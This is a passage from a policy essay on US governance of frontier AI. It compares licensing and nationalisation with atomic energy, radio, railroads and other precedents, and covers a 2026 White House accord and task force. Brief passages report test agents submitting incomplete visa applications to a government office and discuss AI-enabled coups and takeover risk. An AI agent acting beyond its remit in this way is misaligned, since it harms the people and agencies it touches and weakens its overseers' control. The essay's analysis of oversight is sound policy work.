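Officials can also abuse their control for political purposes, and broadcast licences gave presidents an opportunity to do so. On 15 September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told his aides on tape that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Groups that included friends and supporters of his soon challenged the licences of the *Post*'s two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but its share price fell by more than half and it spent heavily on lawyers.

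Democrats had used the system too. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court approved a right of reply on the air. The complaint behind that case came out of a period when the party was organising complaints against right-wing stations, a campaign the journalist Fred Friendly uncovered several years after the ruling.

More recent pressure on broadcasters has come through the power to approve sales as well as licences. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over the editing of an interview. About three weeks later the Federal Communications Commission approved Paramount's sale. The company denied that the two were connected. That September the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that stations might face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his programme off the air the same day. It returned within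 a week, after a public outcry.

The government did not take away a licence in any of these cases. An owner who knows that a renewal or a sale will need approval may give in beforehand, which leaves a court no decision to review. The one-year licences that might suit AI models would let officials apply this pressure every year. Officials already take an interest in the content of models. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he considered ideological bias. Licensing would let a president make the same demand of companies whose models the government does not buy.

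### Who can dismiss a commissioner

Congress usually guarded against such pressure by allowing a president to dismiss commissioners only for cause, as it did in the 1946 Act. The Supreme Court approved this rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). It reversed that position on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upholding by six votes to three Trump's dismissal of the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that he fired them because their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

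Chief Justice Roberts left one exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". Licensing and enforcing rules are executive power, so an AI commission that did either could not have the protection from dismissal that Congress gave the atomic commissioners. The similar protection for members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is probably void too. Trump had already dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Federal Reserve may be safer, since the Court described it in a 2025 order as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

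Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", and so must answer to him, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Justice Sotomayor dissented, writing that Congress may limit the grounds for removal and that the majority had put the president above the other branches. McMahon's first draft would have met Roberts's requirement that such officials answer to the president.

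Trump announced on social media that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make companies use his preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", a small example of how presidents may come to treat commissions. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal procedure and a cost analysis, and could face a free-speech challenge. Those obstacles do not depend on who can fire the commissioners. Congress can still demand information from a commission, limit its powers by statute, require it to give public reasons and let courts review its decisions. Congress might also be able to protect members of a purely advisory body, like the General Advisory Committee, from being fired, though no court has yet said so.

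### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States had no AI commission at the end of 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump called the approach self-policing.

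Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it independently, and a committee of the board will receive both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. The companies are to develop standards together. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

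On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the force's members Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Michael and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, also a member, were the Pentagon's leading figures in its dispute with Anthropic. They had recently tried to exclude the company from military work, and they now advise on how to supervise it.

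The Force can make recommendations but cannot issue licenses, impose fines or order recalls. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of its charter, cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, industry will remain the main manager of the risks, and the Force will look for ways to strengthen the government's response under existing law. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The White House can extend the Force's work or move that work to an agency.

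Its leaders have spoken more firmly than that. Clayton said on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was considering compulsory incident reporting, and that he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's test agents had submitted to the State Department. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor wants officials to be able to verify the companies' claims. Compulsory reporting for the whole industry would probably need a statute.

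Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how its controls will work. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The committees could finish their first review just before the Force reports, but the White House statement did not mention publishing the results.

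| Check | Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Accord and task force, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Five commissioners whom the Senate had confirmed | The companies; the Force advises the president |
| Technical review | Scientists whom the president appointed | An auditor whom each company hires |
| Information for Congress | A committee with a right to full information | No formal right under the accord |
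| Protection from dismissal | Only for cause | None |
| Penalty for a breach | Prison, for the most serious | None |

The Justice Department has meanwhile centralised its own work. Its Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, deals with the White House group on the department's behalf. National Law Review (2026) reports that prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This requirement would give senior appointees early warning of any case against a company the White House was negotiating with, though it would not itself give them a veto.

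### What the new Congress may change

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, although ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) says House leaders will put health care first. The quickest change will be in Congress's access to information. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and their committees will be able to issue subpoenas from January. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, which reports these developments, predicts that hearings will come before laws.

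The bills under discussion differ widely. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm their systems do if the same conduct would be unlawful for a person. Others favour a federal charter like a bank's, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, proposes an independent agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, though after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss its head at will.

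Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Trahan as objecting that the Force lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and a single veto could prolong that lack until 2029. Congress could still restore one of the checks of 1946 by setting up a committee with a technical staff, which requires nobody's signature, but it cannot on its own write into law the duty to keep that committee informed.

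### One government or several companies

If Congress overcame these obstacles and put frontier AI in public hands, the main objection would be that a government with the best models is harder to restrain than several companies. A company can refuse to serve someone, but it cannot arrest them or classify its reasons. Its staff can leave for a competitor and its customers can buy elsewhere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) also argues that anyone seizing a country has always needed the co-operation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace them. This warning applies to the heads of AI companies as well as to heads of state.

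Competition is a weaker restraint than this suggests. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the department still had contracts with three other developers, and a government needs only one willing supplier. Customers who leave an unreliable company protect themselves, but not the people harmed by someone else's use of a model.

Those who favour public control argue that only elected officials answer to everyone affected. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's founders. The Constitution bars the government, but not private companies, from censoring speech or punishing people without due process. This is a strong reason not to leave the decisions to developers, but a less convincing case for public ownership, because voters can exercise control only if they know what the government is doing with its models. They knew little about the hydrogen bomb, and a model used for intelligence work would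 be just as secret.

*Slaughter* adds to that worry. It gives voters a clearer person to blame, but it also means that one president could dismiss any official running a public AI project for disagreeing. A private owner at least has the money and the legal right to resist. Zenith defeated the Commerce Secretary in 1926 because it had a station to defend, and Anthropic won its case in San Francisco, though it lost the one in Washington. A contractor operating the government's own model would have much less to sue over. Under present American law, the risk of abuse is therefore greater if the state owns frontier AI than if it licenses private developers under narrow rules.

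Private owners are a check only while they disagree with the government. When the utilities and the Atomic Energy Commission both wanted the Fermi reactor, unions challenged it in court. They could do so because the 1954 Act gave people affected by a reactor a right to a hearing. An AI statute would need to give outsiders a similar right and enough public information to use it.

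## How far frontier AI resembles the earlier technologies

The unions that challenged the Fermi reactor had time to go to court because a nuclear plant takes years to build and cannot move. A developer can train an AI model in months, and a thief can copy its weights in minutes. Rules that worked for reactors, railroads or radio may therefore work badly for AI if they relied on features that AI lacks. The table compares AI with the older technologies on six features, describing each older technology as it was when the American government limited private control of it.

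| Feature | Uranium, 1946 | Radio frequencies, 1927 | Railroad track, 1887 | Electric wires, 1907 | Patented inventions | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid for development | The government | Nobody made the frequencies; owners paid for their stations | Mostly private investors, with some public land | Mostly private investors | Usually the inventor or an employer | Mostly private investors, building on public research |
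| Point of control | Plants that make fissionable material | The frequency | The route | The local network | The exclusive legal right | Chips and data centres; weights while they stay secret |
| Ease of copying | Very hard | Impossible: a second station causes interference | Very expensive | Expensive and wasteful | Often easy, but illegal | Weights in minutes; a rival model only at great expense |
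| Who holds it | One country | About 700 American stations | Many companies, but often one per town | Usually one company per city | One owner per patent | About five American companies and several Chinese ones |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Rights last a fixed term of years | New models within months |
| Harm from misuse | Mass death | Interference, propaganda | Unfair prices | Unfair prices | Unaffordable goods | From ordinary fraud to, possibly, mass death |

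### Who paid for development

The government paid for the bomb, but private investors have paid for most of frontier AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. That is fourteen times the total for American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, which was about $20.4 billion. The public figure leaves out tax breaks and government spending on AI research before 2013, so the real gap is smaller, though probably still very large.

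Data centres cost even more. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital investments that year to total $720 billion to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, they spend as much as the Manhattan Project cost, in today's money, about every two weeks.

Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash in one quarter than their businesses generated, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

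Advocates of public ownership answer that money was only one input. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, as Senator Sanders does, that the public built AI. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that "influence does not create ownership", since every inventor uses earlier inventions.

American governments have generally paid people who held a recognised title and ignored other contributions. When the Tennessee Valley Authority built the Norris Dam in the 1930s, it displaced more than 15,000 people. Landowners received some compensation, but sharecroppers and tenant farmers on the same land got nothing (Fortune, 2026). Writers have done somewhat better because they hold copyright. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, but the claim concerned pirated copies of their books, and the judge had already ruled that training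 on lawfully bought books was fair use. Most people whose words trained the models have no comparable claim, so giving the public a share would require a political decision to tax.

Governments controlled the prices of railroads and electric utilities even though these were privately funded. For AI, private funding mainly affects how much a government would have to pay to take ownership, and that cost makes the 1946 model of government-owned atomic energy so hard to repeat.

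### Compute in place of uranium

Enrichment plants and reactors were a good point of control because nobody could make a bomb without them. The closest equivalent in AI is compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compute is easier to control than nuclear material. The goods that nuclear exporting countries have agreed to restrict each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have one to three. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

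Data centres are also hard to hide. AI data centres can together draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State at its peak, according to Stanford HAI. Belfield proposes that governments let a company acquire large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts regulation. This would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's control of uranium, except that the Commission owned its plants. The American government owns neither ASML nor TSMC, so it depends on export rules and the co-operation of their home governments.

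A law about uranium can also rely on a fixed quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, and that figure has hardly needed revision. Compute has no such fixed quantity. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Suppose that rate continues, and a model today needs 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. In two years an equally capable model would need

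10^25 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^24 operations,

an eighth as many. A regulator that kept the threshold where it was would miss the new model, and one that kept lowering it would have to supervise more and more small companies. Belfield expects thresholds to rise, so that they cover only the few largest models. That is sensible if the danger comes mainly from new capabilities, but it gives up control of older ones as they become cheap.

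Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that the link between compute and capability has already broken. He notes that OpenAI used less computation in initial training for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, then improved GPT-5 by other methods. He also cites DeepSeek, which reported a training cost of under $6 million for a model that rivalled OpenAI's best. But that figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not earlier research, and the largest companies' spending of $700 billion a year suggests they think compute still matters. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their force if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

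The most serious difference is that controlling compute lets a state restrict who trains a model much more effectively than who has a copy. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips of 141 gigabytes each. A 10-gigabit connection can copy them in about nine minutes. Confiscating a bomb's uranium disables the bomb, but if a state confiscated every chip that DeepSeek used, the published model would still be available to anyone with a server.

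Chips still limit what people can do with a published model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call open weights "inert" until someone supplies the computing power, software and engineers to run them. Serving millions of customers takes many chips, so a government could restrict a large commercial service by limiting its supply of chips, but someone who wants help with one cyberattack needs very few.

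### Open weights and foreign developers

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb until 1949, but no country has such a monopoly in AI. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord train frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Grogan lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as independent Chinese developers of strong models, and all three publish downloadable weights. American private investment in AI was more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but the comparison leaves out state money. By 2025 China had 85 AI supercomputers with full or partial public ownership, compared with 41 in North America.

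If a government regulated only the leading developers, it could keep a capability to itself only for as long as open models trailed closed ones. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. A year later, using a broader index of capability, it estimated an average lag of around three months. The methods differ, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much, and neither estimate is current. Grogan's claim that open models have already caught up goes further than Epoch's estimates support. Such comparisons can also understate the lag because they cover published models, and Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Mythos, from the general public.

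On these figures, strict control of American developers would secure a lead of months, whereas the atomic monopoly lasted four years. A lead that short can still be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos to companies responsible for critical software so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities in it before others had a similar tool. A licence that delayed general release for the same purpose could do a lot of good, even if the capability did not stay secret for long.

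American export law bans the direct sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but LaC News24 reports that it does not stop them from using such chips remotely in someone else's data centre. Tighter rules at home can also help foreign competitors. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the restriction on Fable 5 gave foreign customers a reason to prefer Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off. Radio frequencies and railroad routes had no comparable foreign substitutes.

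Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for a government to deny AI to other people, but easier for the government to use AI itself. Grogan points out that a government with its own copy of a model does not depend on a supplier's policies or finances. The Pentagon would have had no dispute with Anthropic over the use of Claude if an open model had served it equally well.

### Speed and harm

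The railroads still existed when the duties imposed on them in 1887 became enforceable nearly two decades later, but AI developers replace their models within months. The 1887 requirement that charges be "reasonable and just" remained usable as the industry changed greatly because it contained no technical detail, whereas a limit on the number of computing operations can become outdated before courts have interpreted it. The drawback of vague duties is delay, since judges took years to decide what they meant. An AI law could combine a lasting duty, such as protecting the public from dangerous capabilities, with tests that an agency may update every few months.

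An overcharged railroad shipper could get a refund, but deaths from an atomic bomb are irreversible. The possible harms from AI range from correctable to irreversible. Most customers use it for writing and programming, where mistakes are usually correctable. But Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Ackerman also criticizes a draft bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. The threshold does not by itself excuse smaller harms, but it leaves them to other laws.

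The nuclear comparison persuades people mainly because of this last feature. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the comparison. According to the Cairo Review, he argues that his chips also run video games and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". This is a good objection to treating every chip like plutonium, but a weaker one to controlling the few models with dangerous skills, since uranium has peaceful uses too. By 1946, Congress had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas the evidence for a comparable AI disaster still consists of tests and forecasts. Such evidence can more easily justify checking models before release, which does little harm if the forecasts prove wrong, than taking over the industry.

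### Control of models and freedom of speech

Regulating freight rates and electricity prices raised no question of free speech, and courts allowed more control of radio than of newspapers because frequencies were scarce. AI models produce words, and the number of models isn't limited by scarce frequencies. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, warns that if the government owns shares in AI companies, decisions about what a model may say will become political. He expects pressure like that on U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, as saying that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself".

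Developers could also object on their own behalf. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician whom the government had required to get a licence before publishing encryption code online. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that a program's source code is protected speech. A third agreed in 2001 but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

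Model weights resemble the DVD program more than Bernstein's code, because programmers can learn how software works by reading its source code but can't learn much by reading a model's billions of numbers. A ban on publishing the weights of models that are good at attacking computers would therefore have a reasonable chance in court, if it restricted no more than necessary. Judges have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

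The objection would seldom apply to rules on prices, equal access or the security of weights. It would apply directly to requiring a licence to publish weights, and a licence that depended on a model's political views would almost certainly be void. Public ownership could be worse for users than any of these. The Supreme Court lets the government choose its own message when it is the speaker, so a court might treat the slant of a state-owned model as the government's own opinion and allow it. Thierer's argument is therefore strong against state ownership but much weaker against a safety licence with narrow grounds for refusal.

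### Technologies the government left in private hands

Atomic energy, radio, railroads and utilities are all cases in which the government acted, and some of the features they share may be just as common where it did nothing. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave an example of this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had looked at a few fast-growing countries that repressed trade unions and concluded that repression helped growth. When she added other developing countries, the connection largely disappeared.

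The American telegraph is a useful comparison because Britain nationalized the same technology. Congress paid $30,000 for Samuel Morse's first line, which opened between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and the Post Office ran it for a time. Morse offered to sell the government his patent rights, but Congress declined and private companies built the network. By 1866 one of them, Western Union, had absorbed its main rivals. A law that year let companies run their lines along public roads in exchange for giving the government the right to buy them out after five years at an appraised price. Congress never used the option, and dozens of bills for a government telegraph failed. It did not regulate telegraph companies as common carriers until 1910.

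British newspapers campaigned for public ownership of the telegraph because they wanted cheaper telegrams. The leading American papers already had favourable terms with Western Union through the Associated Press, their shared news agency, so they had much less reason to complain. The two countries' different treatment of the telegraph therefore had less to do with the technology than with who wanted change.

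Computer chips had military value from the start. The federal government bought every chip American companies made in 1962, and still bought more than a third of them in 1968. It restricted exports to the Soviet bloc but did not take over the manufacturers. Several companies competed to supply the Pentagon, which often insisted on a second source for important parts, so no single manufacturer could hold out against it. The government did not take a stake in Intel until 2025, when only three companies in the world could still make the most advanced chips.

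The federal government gave up its control of the internet. The Defense Department paid for the first network, and the National Science Foundation later ran the main one and restricted commercial traffic on it. Congress loosened those limits in 1992, and in 1995 the foundation shut down its network and left the traffic to private companies. The Federal Communications Commission later tried to treat internet providers as common carriers, but a federal appeals court struck down its latest attempt in January 2025.

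| Case | War or military rivalry | Breakdown | Monopoly pricing | Mainly public money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | No | No | Yes | State monopoly |
| Radio, 1927 | No | Yes | Feared | No | Licences |
| Railroads, 1887 | No | No | Yes | No | Duty to serve |
| Railroads, 1917 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Temporary seizure |
| Electricity, 1907 | No | No | Yes | No | Regulated profit |
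| Telegraph, 1866–1910 | No | No | Yes | No | Little control until 1910 |
| Semiconductors, 1960s | Yes | No | No | Largely, through purchases | Export limits only |
| Internet, 1990s | No | No | No | Yes | Transfer to private companies |

Public funding predicts very little about state control, since it preceded both the strictest control and the state's most complete withdrawal. Every case of strong control involved a war, a breakdown or a complaint about monopoly prices, but the telegraph and semiconductors each had one of these and remained largely free of state control. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and several of the entries are debatable.

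Frontier AI today looks most like semiconductors in the 1960s, because it matters to the military and the government has several competing suppliers. By this comparison, a state takeover would become more likely if the number of developers fell to one or two, or if a disaster made the present arrangement look as unworkable as radio did during the interference of 1926. However, people fear that AI could help an amateur build a weapon, which semiconductors could not do.

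Some demands for state control came to nothing. In the 2010s many politicians called Facebook a public utility, and in 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed regulating the biggest technology companies as "platform utilities". Reason magazine argues that young people lost interest in Facebook before the government did much about it, and predicts the same for today's AI leaders. That may happen, because models replace one another quickly. But many of those young people moved to TikTok, and Congress then ordered its Chinese owner to sell it, so the market alone did not decide who would control social media.

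### Three positions on the precedents

Spencer Ackerman uses the atomic comparison for its political force, and thinks the current owners of AI companies "should get nothing". After a reader told him how much France had paid to nationalize companies in the 1980s, he stressed that he wanted no such payments. France's constitutional court had rejected the government's first compensation formula in January 1982 because it paid too little. An American court would probably be at least as strict.

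Ackerman set out the legal steps in November 2025 in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay in his newsletter, Forever Wars. He accepts that the *Youngstown* decision and the loss of the requisition power in 1953 are obstacles. He would have the government wait for AI companies to ask for a bailout, then use the Defense Production Act to impose contract prices just short of confiscation. He would also have Congress restore the requisition power, and suggests that threatening to add justices might persuade the Supreme Court to abandon *Youngstown*. Overturning that case would give presidents more power to seize property but would not remove the duty to pay for it.

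Like Sanders, he answers the point about private investment by saying that the public generated the data. He also argues that executives who say AI is vital to national security can hardly complain when the government agrees. Sam Altman gave his case some support when he said, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, that it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project, though Altman did not think that likely on the current path.

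Adam Thierer instead cites broadcasting, where regulation protected established companies, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run the board, found it so close to the airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer contrasts these cases with the internet, where companies could experiment without asking permission. He does not mention that the government built the early internet, or discuss nuclear energy, which worries his opponents most. His examples are good evidence that regulators can hold back competition and raise prices, but airlines and broadcasters posed no danger comparable to the one people fear from AI. He accepts some rules, and prefers taxes and regulations that apply to every industry.

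Like the researchers who coined "soft nationalization", the Cairo Review article treats a takeover as a last resort and predicts that American control will grow in stages, from reports and tests, to conditions on releasing models, to secret government versions of models and priority access to chips. It lists four possible triggers for harder control: a model with alarming new skills, a major development that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It expects the Chinese state to steer private developers through licences, purchases and computing power, because a takeover could drive away their best researchers.

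This account allows for the differences between AI and uranium better than the other two because it does not require the government to own anything. Barnett and Scher likewise expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and doubt that light regulation can last. But a theory of gradual control can fit almost any new rule, and events have not neatly followed the order it predicts. In June the government restricted Fable 5 before it had any compulsory system for testing models.

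State control also shrank in some of the older cases. Congress returned the railroads to their owners and later deregulated most of their rates, and it opened reactors and nuclear fuel to private ownership. In each case officials or companies could show that the emergency had passed or that the rules cost too much. With AI, it may be hard to show that the emergency has passed, because every new model can bring a new danger.
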